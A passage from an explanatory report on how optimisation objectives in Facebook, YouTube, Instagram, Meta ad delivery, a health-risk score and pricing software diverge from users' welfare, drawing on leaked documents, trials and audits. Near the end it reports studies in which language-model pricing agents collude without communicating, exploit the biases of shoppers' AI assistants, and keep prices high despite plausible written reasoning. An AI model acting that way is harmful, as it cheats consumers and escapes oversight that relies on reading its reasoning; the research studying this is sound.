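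Curiosity can therefore raise engagement with posts people dislike as well as posts they enjoy. The evidence that readers of hateful posts are worse off is only suggestive. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues revised the paper in May 2026. Its abstract still describes a trade-off between toxicity and engagement but no longer includes the claim that engagement and users' welfare may diverge.

Showing users less toxic content may benefit other people more than the users themselves. When participants saw less toxic content, the average toxicity of their own posts and comments fell by 30 per cent on Facebook and 25 per cent on Twitter. This benefits their readers, including those who never installed anything.

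### The size of the gap and the cost of closing it

Users' ratings of individual posts suggest that engagement ranking serves them tolerably well, except on politics. The time they spend on social media appears to depart further from what they want. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) paid people $2.50 for every hour they cut from their social media use, and use fell by 56 minutes a day. They also let people limit their own future use. People with perfect self-control would not need such limits, yet the limits substantially reduced use. From these responses, the researchers estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use.

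The 31 per cent figure is a rough estimate of the impulsive reading described in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. The estimate also depends on a model, and it does not mean that the same share of posts is bad, since people may regret only how long they kept reading.

A platform paid by advertisers would lose money if it removed the use that comes from poor self-control. Removing all of it would reduce advert views by about 31 per cent, if adverts are spread evenly over people's time. In the toxicity experiment, Facebook showed people about 36 adverts an hour, worth about 24 cents in total. Each regretted hour therefore earns the company little, but there are a great many of them. A subscription service would lose money only if people who watch less cancel more often.

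Platforms lose much less when they improve the choice of posts. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Facebook lost 0.37 minutes a day, under 3 per cent of the 14 minutes that participants in the toxicity experiment spent there on a desktop computer, and X gained time. The loss from removing toxic content falls in between. On these estimates, Facebook would lose about a quarter of its desktop advert views, which is reason enough for a firm to hesitate even if it knows about the harm.

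That loss would probably be smaller if a platform's rivals hid toxic posts too. When the extension hid such posts, users spent about 2.3 fewer minutes a day on the three platforms, summing the estimates for each, and 1.8 more minutes on other sites, mostly other social media. The estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that most of the lost time went to competitors.

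## Internal documents: gaps that companies knew about

Outside experiments can estimate what a platform would lose by closing a specification gap, but they cannot show who at the company knew about it, when, or what reason they gave for leaving it open. That evidence comes from documents that employees leak and from records that companies must hand over in lawsuits, a process called discovery.

It is harder to tell how typical a document is, because leakers, journalists and lawyers choose what the public sees. Gizmodo, which published some of the papers that former employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021, called their record of Facebook's ranking decisions "unfiltered, if fragmented". Companies also try to influence the selection. *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (Horwitz, 2025) reports that Meta opposed the unsealing of documents in the American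 litigation over young people and social media. If a company's staff write a million messages a year and one in ten thousand is alarming, a lawyer can find a hundred alarming exhibits, even if the company is usually careful.

A record of a company's decision is better evidence than a record of an employee's remark. A ranking weight, for example, affects every user whose feed it orders, whatever staff thought of it. Tech Oversight's *YouTube* (2026), a campaign group's digest of court exhibits, includes a 2012 email in which a Google employee wrote that the goal was "viewer addiction". The email was about a video-making app, and Newswav's report does not make clear whether Google ever released the app. Google called such exhibits "cherry-picked, decade-old excerpts".

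Missing records are also difficult to interpret. James Beser, who manages YouTube's products for children, testified that his team kept its chat history switched off because junior staff took old messages out of context. Lawyers may also find few documents because a company does little research. *Measuring Risk II* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026), which compares court exhibits with companies' official risk assessments, describes Snapchat's owner, Snap, as such a company.

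Internal research seldom settles whether a product caused a harm. Tech Oversight (2026) lists a 2018 Facebook document that associates use of the site with lower well-being, but according to the same document the effect reverses over time. Hindustan Times' *Meta, YouTube negligence* reports that in Meta research from 2020, 32 per cent of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Such answers give a company good reason to investigate, but self-reports cannot establish the cause.

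### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In late 2017, people were commenting, liking and resharing less on Facebook. CNN Business' *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* reports that the company quickly drew up a plan that December to rank posts by a new objective, "meaningful social interactions" or MSI. *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design* quotes the Wall Street Journal's list of the points each interaction earned in 2018.

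| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

The system then multiplied the points according to the two people's relationship, such as whether they were friends. The invented post B, with its quarrels, outranked post A under the weights of 1 and 30.

Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, according to a CNN report carried by KVIA. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction, and Facebook adjusted the weights on relationships accordingly. But the question was only about people who take part in an exchange, not the many who just read it.

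*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) describes Facebook's internal debate over emoji reactions. From 2017, the company counted each reaction, including "angry", as five likes, on the theory that an emoji showed a stronger response. A staff member warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied, "It's possible." Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, encouraged users to click "angry" on things they disliked, although this would lead the system to show them more of the same.

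In 2019, the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. Nieman Lab (2021) describes another internal report from that year, which found that MSI had pushed up articles on divisive topics such as abortion and guns. The company therefore knew about this gap by 2019 at the latest.

The table shows how many likes each reaction was worth, with the changes that staff proposed in 2019.

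| | Angry | Love and sad |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| Proposed in 2019 | 0 or 1 | 4 |
| 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

Until 2020, a post with a one-in-ten chance of an angry reaction outranked a post with a three-in-ten chance of a like, other things being equal. Either value proposed for angry reactions in 2019 would have reversed that order.

One employee described the proposal as an easy fix that raised fewer policy concerns than trying to detect toxic comments. But at the last minute, Facebook dropped the plan to apply it worldwide. A staff member later wrote that "the voice of caution won out", because the company decided not to treat emotions differently from one another. The idea later came up again and failed. Facebook changed course in 2020, after further research found that people consistently disliked receiving angry reactions to their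 posts.

The reason recorded for the 2019 decision fits none of the four usual causes of a gap. Staff had identified the harm and had a fix that took little work, and the objection was to ranking emotions, not to losing revenue. The objection had some substance, since another employee had pointed out that posts that provoke anger might be essential to protest movements. Managers may also have had unrecorded worries about engagement. Executives overruled some other proposals, so this explanation may not be typical.

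When Facebook set the weight on anger to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, while their activity was unaffected. Activity may have held steady because angry clicks were so small a share of the total. In 2020, people clicked "angry" about 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes and 11 billion "love" reactions. Even at four points each, angry clicks supplied less than 2 per cent of all the points from likes and reactions. They still affected what users saw because they clustered on particular kinds of post.

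Commercial pressure is easier to see in Facebook's initial weights. The company gave very high weights to features it wanted people to adopt, and live video could count up to 600 times as much as an ordinary post. According to one internal document, this helped several low-quality videos spread extremely fast. After the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook immediately capped the multiplier at 60, so a lack of engineering time cannot explain why it had stayed high.

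Another gap looks like an oversight. When Facebook's system classified a post as harmful, it could cut the post's score in half. In 2019, a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but some scored as much as a billion and could still reach the top of a feed after being halved. Bringing such a post down to the average would have taken more than 20 halvings. A constraint, such as removing the post from recommendations, would have worked at any score.

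In October 2021, Facebook said that it still gave angry reactions zero weight and that it also demoted posts with a disproportionate share of them. It did not publish its weights, so outsiders could not check them the way they can check X's. Meta has since added predicted survey answers to its ranking of Reels, so the ranking also takes account of the judgement of viewers who never comment.

### Meta's limits on action against scam adverts

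Fraudulent adverts show a different weakness, because Meta already had a rule against them. Advertisers on Facebook and Instagram compete in automatic auctions, and the system is designed to match adverts to each user's interests, so someone who clicks on a scam is likely to see more scams. In late 2025, Reuters used internal documents covering about four years to describe how Meta handled the problem. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the articles.

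In 2022, Meta classed scam adverts as a "low severity" problem, and staff noted a lack of investment in automated detection. The company told them to concentrate on fraudsters who impersonated celebrities and big brands, because those scams risked upsetting public figures and advertisers. In 2023, after layoffs, safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96 per cent of them. The new aim was to dismiss no more than 75 per cent of valid reports. The causes recorded up to this point were mostly low priority and too few staff.

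By late 2024, Meta had projected that 10.1 per cent of that year's revenue, about $16bn, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. Adverts with clear signs of fraud brought in about $7bn a year, and users saw an estimated 15 billion of them a day.

Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems were at least 95 per cent certain of fraud. Some such threshold is unavoidable, because bans also hit honest businesses. Suppose that p is the probability of fraud, H is the harm from leaving a fraudster in place, and C is the cost of banning an honest advertiser. A ban is worthwhile if:

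pH > (1 − p)C

The threshold is therefore C/(C + H). At 0.95, C is 19 times H, so the rule makes sense if a wrongful ban is 19 times as bad as a missed fraudster. If Meta counted only a fifth of the true harm in H, counting all of it would lower the threshold to about 0.79. The one-fifth figure is hypothetical. The formula also leaves out Meta's milder penalty for suspected fraudsters below the threshold, who were charged more in its ad auctions. Tests of these "penalty bids" showed fewer scam reports and a slight fall in advertising revenue, according to Meta spokesman Andy Stone, so Meta did accept some loss in that case.

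According to a February 2025 document, the Meta team that vets suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would reduce the company's total revenue by more than 0.15 per cent, or about $135m, in the first half of the year. The manager in charge wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails," and noted that the limit also covered honest adverts blocked by mistake.

The cap is a constraint, but one written to protect income. The two kinds of rule give opposite instructions:

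- Protecting users: earn as much as possible, while keeping scam adverts below a fixed level.
- Protecting income: remove as many scam adverts as possible, while keeping lost revenue below a fixed level.

If fraud doubles, a company under the first rule has to give up more revenue, whereas under the second, users see more fraud. If prohibited adverts still made up 10.1 per cent of revenue in early 2025, they brought in about $9.1bn in those six months, and the cap was 1.5 per cent of that.

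Stone replied that the 0.15 per cent figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta's targets partly support this. The company planned to cut the share of revenue from prohibited adverts to 7.3 per cent by the end of 2025. On half a year's revenue, that reduction is worth about $2.5bn, roughly 19 times the cap. The target and the cap are compatible if honest advertisers quickly buy most of the freed advertising space. Otherwise, the cap must have been looser than the manager's message suggests.

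Stone also called the 10.1 per cent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate adverts, but he declined to give a corrected figure. He said that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58 per cent in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025. The removals show effort, but reports can also fall because people stop filing them.

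The clearest evidence that revenue mattered concerns China, whose companies spent more than $18bn on advertising with Meta in 2024. Meta calculated that 19 per cent of it came from scams and other banned content. A dedicated team cut the share to 9 per cent in the second half of the year. The company then asked the team to pause, citing a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck", and later disbanded it. By mid-2025, the share was back to about 16 per cent. Stone said that the team was always temporary, and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble efforts everywhere.

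In May 2025, Meta staff found that 800 Chinese advertising accounts had run $28m of prohibited adverts in a month. More than three-quarters of the spending came from accounts that had special protection because they belonged to Meta's partner agencies. When someone asked whether Meta would punish the partners, a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts that had run only $2.8m of the adverts. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said that these numbers were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

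A broader fix would be to verify every advertiser's identity. Staff estimated that this would cost about $2bn to introduce and could reduce revenue by up to 4.8 per cent, or about $7.9bn at 2024 levels. Meta could have made the change in any country in less than six weeks, and it did so in Taiwan once the threatened fines exceeded its profits there. Stone described verification as "not a silver bullet". In Meta's tests, it immediately cut scam adverts by up to 29 per cent where the law required it.

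Meta also compared the fines it expected, up to $1bn, with its revenue from the adverts that carried the most legal risk, $3.5bn every six months. In the accident model, such a firm expects to pay for only a small share λ of the harm. According to the same document, leaders decided to act only when regulators were about to. Stone denied that this was company policy. The U.S. Virgin Islands Department of Justice (2025) has sued Meta over these practices, but its complaint relies on the Reuters articles and so does not independently confirm them.

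### YouTube and Instagram records from the 2026 trials

Records about young users came out in two sets of court cases. In one, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026, and YouTube has appealed the verdict (Huamani, 2026). The other is a large group of federal lawsuits in northern California, whose public docket contains the YouTube exhibits discussed here.

YouTube began ranking videos by watch time in 2012. A senior engineer later wrote that pursuing this goal meant "essentially ignoring the initial intention" a user had when opening the site. In 2015, YouTube added autoplay, which starts another video when one ends. Chapman and Steinberg report that autoplay raised watch time by 8 per cent on desktop computers and 4 per cent overall, and that executives called it the most impactful launch in YouTube's history. According to the plaintiffs, internal research found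 that autoplay's share of watch time roughly doubled at night.

In 2018, YouTube's researchers reviewed outside studies and drew a diagram of how recommendations could feed an "addiction cycle". The company also had figures on its own users. American teenagers watched an average of 88 minutes a day, according to Exhibit 772, a set of papers for a 2019 strategy meeting. About 7 per cent of teenagers on YouTube watched past midnight on school nights. In a survey of young users, 13 per cent regretted how long they had stayed, and 30 per cent said that YouTube had cut into their sleep.

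The same papers include a goal of increasing the number of habitual users. Tech Oversight quotes another passage, in which staff wrote that driving more frequent daily use was "not well aligned with our efforts to improve digital wellbeing", and concludes that YouTube "chose usage over health". The passage is strong evidence that staff saw the conflict, but it does not show how managers resolved it. Tech Oversight also combines this passage with a remark about a "zero-sum trade-off", which was about comments and suggested videos competing for space on a phone screen.

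Exhibit 1061, a 2021 plan for YouTube's digital well-being work, mentions a tool to help users with sleep and late-night viewing. An employee wrote that the team had looked into the idea but that it "generally just wasn't as high a ROI" (return on investment) as some other projects. Tech Oversight takes this to mean that protecting children's sleep was not profitable enough. But a team planning well-being work might also use the term to mean the benefit to users per month of engineering. In that case, the team had limited engineering time and chose projects that would help people more. The quoted words fit either explanation, and a list of the competing projects would help settle the matter.

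In 2021, YouTube closed part of the gap by turning autoplay off by default for users aged 13 to 17. Staff described the switch to turn it back on as "very prominent", while the plaintiffs say that other tools for limiting screen time were buried in the settings. The record supports the claim that YouTube knew about the gap and fixed it late and only in part, but it does not show that a better fix worked in a test and managers rejected it because of its cost.

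In court, Cristos Goodrow, the engineer who had explained the move to watch time, testified that "YouTube is not designed to maximize time" but to give people the most value. Channels TV's *YouTube Exec Says Goal Was Viewer Value Not Addiction* (2026) reports that the plaintiff's lawyer confronted him with YouTube's earlier goal of more than a billion hours of viewing a day by 2016. Goodrow said that children should not lose sleep because of YouTube, and that it had added timers and prompts to take breaks for this reason. His description fits the later system better than the earlier one, since YouTube began to measure satisfaction alongside engagement in 2016. A system that adds satisfaction to its score does not strictly maximise time, but it can still give time a large weight.

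Zuckerberg gave similar testimony about Instagram. Lawyers showed a 2015 email in which he set a goal of raising the time users spent by 12 per cent, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026). He answered that Meta had since dropped such goals and now aimed to be useful, and that people naturally spend more time on things they value. Quartz quoted him as saying, "I'm not trying to maximize time spent."

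The documents suggest that time spent remained an important measure of success. *Takeaways*, by Duffy, Delouya and Miracle, describes a 2022 list of "milestones" that projected a rise in average daily use from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg said these were results to expect from good work, not goals. Yet in a performance review that year, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote that his main aim was to keep the app culturally relevant, "as measured by time, and sharing, particularly with teens". California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial*, which quotes the review, notes that most of the documents that focused on time dated from 2017 or 2018. The review therefore matters as later evidence. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests that a measure used to judge managers will influence their choices even if nobody calls it a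 target.

At Instagram, growth weighed most plainly against a fix in the case of making teenagers' accounts private by default. Tech Oversight (2025) reports that by 2020 the growth team had calculated that the change would lose 1.5 million monthly active teenagers a year, and presents this as the underlying reason Meta did not make it. Meta told Scripps News that the plaintiffs' allegations rely on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions". If the calculation did decide the matter, Meta left this gap open to protect revenue, or at least the growth expected to produce it. In September 2024, Meta began placing all users under 18 in private accounts automatically.

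Instagram allowed filters that imitate cosmetic surgery but did not recommend them. According to the plaintiff's lawyer, experts the company consulted had warned of harm to teenagers. An employee with two teenage daughters wrote to Zuckerberg that she disagreed with the decision. He testified that the reason was free expression and that a ban would have been "paternalistic". As with the angry emoji, managers knew of the concern and gave a principle as their reason for accepting the risk.

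Meta's executives also argued that harming users would be bad business. Mosseri testified that making money at the expense of people's well-being is "not good for the company, over the long run" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Mark Zuckerberg quizzed on kids' Instagram use in social media trial*, 2026). Zuckerberg estimated that teenagers bring in less than 1 per cent of Instagram's revenue, which would leave little immediate profit in exploiting them. But according to Tech Oversight, internal documents as recent as 2024 described recruiting teenagers as "mission critical". A company that values teenagers as future adult customers has a long-run reason to keep them happy, but also to reject any protection that would stop them from joining.

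## Outside audits of health, advertising and pricing systems

Leaks and lawsuits reveal the internal records of only a few companies. For most systems, the best evidence comes from outside audits, in which researchers compare how a system treats different people, adverts or markets and try to infer the cause of any differences. Audits have covered systems that select patients for extra care, deliver adverts and set prices. Removing the differences they found would affect profit differently in each case.

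### A health score that predicted spending

Many American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the organisations buy software that scores patients by their likely need. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used product. By industry estimates, health organisations apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

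The researchers obtained scores and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3 per cent of scores, and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45 per cent. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney failure than White patients with the same score.

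The software did not use race. Its objective was to predict each patient's medical spending in the following year, as a proxy for need. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because they received less care. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, discrimination and lower trust in the health system all contribute. A model that predicts spending accurately will therefore tend to rank a Black patient below an equally ill White one.

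The cost predictions were accurate. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. A firm that monitored only the accuracy of these predictions would have found nothing wrong.

To estimate the size of the gap, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Among the patients selected automatically, the share who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. No working system could match this exactly, because the simulation used information about how ill each patient turned out to be.

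In a more practical test, researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients who scored highest on each model.

| Model trained to predict | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
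| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubles the share of Black patients selected, but it finds fewer of the most expensive patients, which an insurer might see as a drawback. However, the programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies, and they do not reduce spending overall. Even a buyer that only wanted to save money might therefore do better with the avoidable-cost model, which identifies more of the preventable spending and selects about 50% more Black patients than the total-cost model.

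After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the software's maker, which they do not name. The company repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and also found that Black patients had more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores, an excess of 48,772. The researchers and the company then tried a new objective that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. The researchers, who were not paid, planned to help the company build an improved version into a later release.

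This fix was probably cheap to develop, since it used the same patients, data and training process as before, but the paper doesn't report the cost, and some customers may have preferred a tool that predicted spending. There is little sign that the maker chose the proxy to protect revenue. Spending figures are easy to get from insurance claims, and the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used tools by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals and government agencies also built similar systems.

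Human review did little to close the gap. Doctors had a say in who joined the programme, and 19.2 per cent of the patients who enrolled were Black. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3 per cent. If it had used a model of illness to pick the sickest patients at each score, the share would have been 26.9 per cent.

### Who sees an advert for a job

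Advertisers on Facebook choose a target audience, but Facebook decides which members of that audience see the advert. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, spent more than $8,500 on adverts to study Facebook's choice. In their main tests, they ran several adverts at the same time with the same budget and target audience, and varied only the adverts' content and the page they linked to.

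Facebook tells advertisers the sex of the people they reach, but not their race. The researchers therefore used North Carolina's voter records, which list race, to build an audience of White voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others. They could then estimate the racial makeup of the people who saw an advert from Facebook's report of where it had appeared.

The job adverts ran with clicks as the objective, and their audiences differed widely. In the most extreme cases, adverts for timber jobs reached an audience that was 90 per cent male and 72 per cent White. The audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85 per cent female, and the audience for taxi jobs was 75 per cent Black. For housing adverts, the share of Black people in the audience ranged from 51 to over 72 per cent, depending on the property.

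The skew comes from the auction that decides which advert fills each space. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + advert quality score

When the advertiser wants clicks, the estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will click. Suppose a timber company advertising a job bids $1 per click, and the system predicts that 2 per cent of men and 1 per cent of women will click. Leaving quality aside, the advert is worth 2 cents for a man and 1 cent for a woman. If the best rival advert is always worth 1.5 cents, every man sees the job advert and no woman does. If the best rival's value varies evenly between zero and 4 cents, the job advert wins half the auctions for men and a quarter of those for women. With equal numbers of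 auctions for men and women, two-thirds of its audience are men. In either case, some women who would have clicked never see it.

Facebook could make these predictions before anyone had clicked on a new advert. Ali and colleagues made pictures so nearly transparent that people saw only a white square, although the file still contained the image. Adverts with hidden pictures of stereotypically male interests reached more men than those with hidden pictures of stereotypically female ones, and the visible versions produced about the same split. The researchers also swapped the pictures on two running adverts, one for bodybuilding and one for cosmetics. The audiences reversed within an hour, although men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly. Facebook's software was evidently classifying the pictures and predicting who would respond.

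Competition between advertisers also skews who sees an advert. The same advert reached an audience that was more than 55 per cent male on a very low budget and less than 45 per cent male on a high one, probably because other advertisers bid more to reach women and an advertiser with little money loses those auctions. Switching off the click predictions alone would therefore not make delivery even.

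Ali and colleagues do not claim that every skew is harmful. A country music advert that mostly reaches country fans may suit everyone. But a woman who never sees an advert for a timber job has lost an opportunity, and the employer may have wanted her to see it.

Later audits extended the method to other kinds of advert, such as the education adverts in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024). In 2023, under a settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta began adjusting bids on housing adverts to even out who saw them. It then voluntarily did the same for job and credit adverts.

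Imana and colleagues tested the change by running the same advert twice, once with a label that declares it a housing advert and switches the adjustment on. Meta requires the label on real housing adverts, so they used adverts for things like hair products, golf and university courses. The table shows the results for a hair product advert that they expected Meta to show mostly to Black women.

| Label on the advert | Black share of the audience |
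|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Job or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

Meta's voluntary adjustment had much less effect than the one it was legally required to make. The comparison used only one advert, but the difference appeared with each of the three audiences tested.

The researchers also checked whether the adjustment brought each advert close to Meta's target mix of viewers. In all 18 tests of race, the gap was above 10 per cent without the adjustment and below 10 per cent with it. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers could not see Meta's target. They estimated it by averaging the audiences of the adjusted adverts, which would be close to their own average anyway. The hair product comparison does not depend on that estimate.

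Across 36 pairs of adverts, the versions adjusted to even out the audience reached 9.8 per cent fewer people on average, and reaching each thousand people cost 12 per cent more. In four of the six tests with the hair product, fewer people in both groups saw the advert. An advertiser with a fixed budget pays Meta the same amount for a smaller audience, so Meta can pass much of the cost on to advertisers, at least until they spend their money elsewhere.

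Imana and colleagues found that the loss could be avoided with a different method, which splits an advert's budget. It reached more people in every group and cost advertisers less than Meta's system did. Another difficulty is that Meta has to estimate users' race from their surnames and postcodes. *Into the Unknown* (2026) addresses how to correct skewed delivery when demographic data are missing.

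### Pricing software that avoids price wars

A pricing system's objective is usually the seller's own profit, and an omission from that objective can make the firm money. If every seller's software settles on high prices, all the sellers gain at their customers' expense, so none of them has a financial reason to add a constraint against it.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated a market in which programs repeatedly set prices. Each program used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run profit from each price in each situation. The program usually chose the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tried another, and it updated its estimates from the results. The programs could not communicate, and nobody instructed them to cooperate. They still consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price,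 at which no seller could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price.

A simple example shows how high prices can last. The table gives one seller's invented weekly profit.

| | Rival charges a high price | Rival charges a low price |
|---|---|---|
| This seller charges a high price | 6 | 1 |
| This seller charges a low price | 9 | 4 |

In any single week, the low price earns more whatever the rival does. But suppose the rival responds to a price cut by charging the low price for two weeks before returning to the high one. The seller that cut its price gains 3 in the first week, then loses 2 in each of the next two weeks. A program that counts those later weeks will learn to keep its price high. In simulations by Calvano and colleagues, a price cut likewise led to a limited period of punishment and then a gradual return to high prices. The result held with more sellers, unequal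 costs or demand, and several kinds of uncertainty.

Pricing reverses one of the main arguments that firms will correct their objectives out of self-interest. Google and YouTube found better objectives by looking further ahead, but a longer view allows pricing programs to collude. A program that maximised only this week's profit would cut its price, and customers would benefit.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for a similar effect at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations had bought it, so they inferred this from abrupt changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes came around the time the software spread. Stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect profits. To allow for this, the researchers used adoption by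 a chain's headquarters to predict adoption at its stations, since a national decision is less likely to depend on local conditions.

Assad and colleagues then compared margins, the difference between the retail and wholesale price, and report that adopting the software increased them only at stations that had local competitors. In the 2020 version of the study, they found that in markets with two stations, margins did not change when one station adopted the software but rose by 28 per cent when both did. If the margin were 8 cents a litre, a hypothetical figure, that rise would add about €1.12 to the price of a 50-litre tank.

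The pattern fits weaker competition better than lower costs or better demand prediction, either of which should also have benefited stations without competitors. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, discuss another way competition could weaken, in which customers coordinate through a shared software supplier that acts as a hub. The station study did not observe what the software was maximising, so it cannot show whether the stations' programs learned to punish price cuts as the simulated ones did.

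Economists still disagree about how much this kind of learning matters in real markets. A simulated program that stops experimenting too soon might settle on a high price by accident, and better software would then undercut it. The punishments that Calvano and colleagues observed are evidence against that explanation in their simulations. But *Institutional AI* (2026) notes that the stability of high prices depends on the timing of price changes and on what each program can observe, and real markets vary in both. Calvano and colleagues call algorithmic collusion a real risk whose seriousness is "still difficult to assess".

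Language models could make the problem more common, because a seller can state the objective in ordinary words instead of training a program for one market. For this reason, *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) calls them plausible candidates for real pricing work. The evidence so far comes from simulations. *Institutional AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which firms run by language models sold several products and divided the market by specialising in different ones, although they could not communicate. It also cites a 2026 study in which online platforms and sellers separately learned strategies that exploited the biases of customers' AI shopping assistants.

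Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal that it is keeping prices above the competitive level. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine language models in markets with two or three sellers. The model whose written reasoning best matched the structure of its decisions still kept prices above that level in both kinds of market.

### What an outsider can establish

An auditor who controls the inputs can identify a cause without seeing any code. Ali and colleagues ran adverts for timber and taxi jobs that competed for the same people at the same time, so the difference in who saw them must have come from how Facebook handled their content. This conclusion does not extend to how Facebook delivers job adverts in general, and the researchers could not see Facebook's predictions or the reasons for them.

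Obermeyer and colleagues could go further because they had the software's inputs, scores and objective, along with patients' medical records. Someone who saw only the scores could have found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, but would have had to guess why, and could not have shown as clearly that changing what the model predicts would remove most of the difference.

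Even an official reviewer may have limited access to a company's data. The firm that checks Meta's housing adverts recalculates the results from totals that Meta supplies. It cannot see Meta's internal data and receives no information about costs. Imana and colleagues found the rise in advertisers' costs by buying adverts themselves. An audit can also be out of date within a week if the company changes its system.

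None of these methods can establish intent. The health software maker's cooperation suggests an oversight, but a company that knew about the problem might also cooperate once outsiders found it. The higher petrol margins are consistent with programs that learned to avoid price wars, managers who bought the software for that purpose, or a private agreement between stations.

An audit can, however, establish a date by which a company must have known about a problem. In 2019, when the US housing department sued Facebook over discrimination in housing adverts, the company replied that there was "no evidence" that its delivery system contributed. Ali and colleagues published their results soon afterwards, and later changed the labels on some of their charts at Facebook's request. Somebody at the company had therefore read the paper, so the company knew about the skew from then on, whatever staff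 had known before. Meta did not begin adjusting housing adverts until 2023, and the audits cannot show why it took four years.

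## Accident and incident investigations

After a public failure, officials can demand a company's logs, e-mails and procedures, including records that outside auditors never see, and a company under pressure sometimes publishes its own account. This evidence is detailed but selective, because investigators rarely look at firms that skipped the same check without a failure. Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. In the accident model, even the best level of care leaves some chance of failure, so it matters how much the missing check would have cost and who had reason to ask for it.

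### Knight Capital's order router

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460m in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The fault was in its order router, software that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A router carries out instructions rather than maximising a proxy, so the case is more relevant to constraints and monitoring than to objectives.

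The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American brokers, traced the fault to 2003 in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). That year Knight stopped using a feature called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and never tested whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers.

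When the programme opened, orders that reached the eighth server set off Power Peg. With no working counter, the server kept buying and selling after filling each order, and turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight was left with about $3.5bn of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15bn of others it didn't own. While looking for the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which set off Power Peg on those as well.

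| Check | What Knight had | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Installing new code | One technician | A second person to review the work |
| Automatic warnings | 97 e-mails with the words "Power Peg disabled", sent before the market opened | Staff whose job was to read them |
| Limit on positions | A $2m limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up | A link that would stop orders at the limit |
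| Live monitoring | A screen showing positions | Automatic alerts, or the limits themselves |

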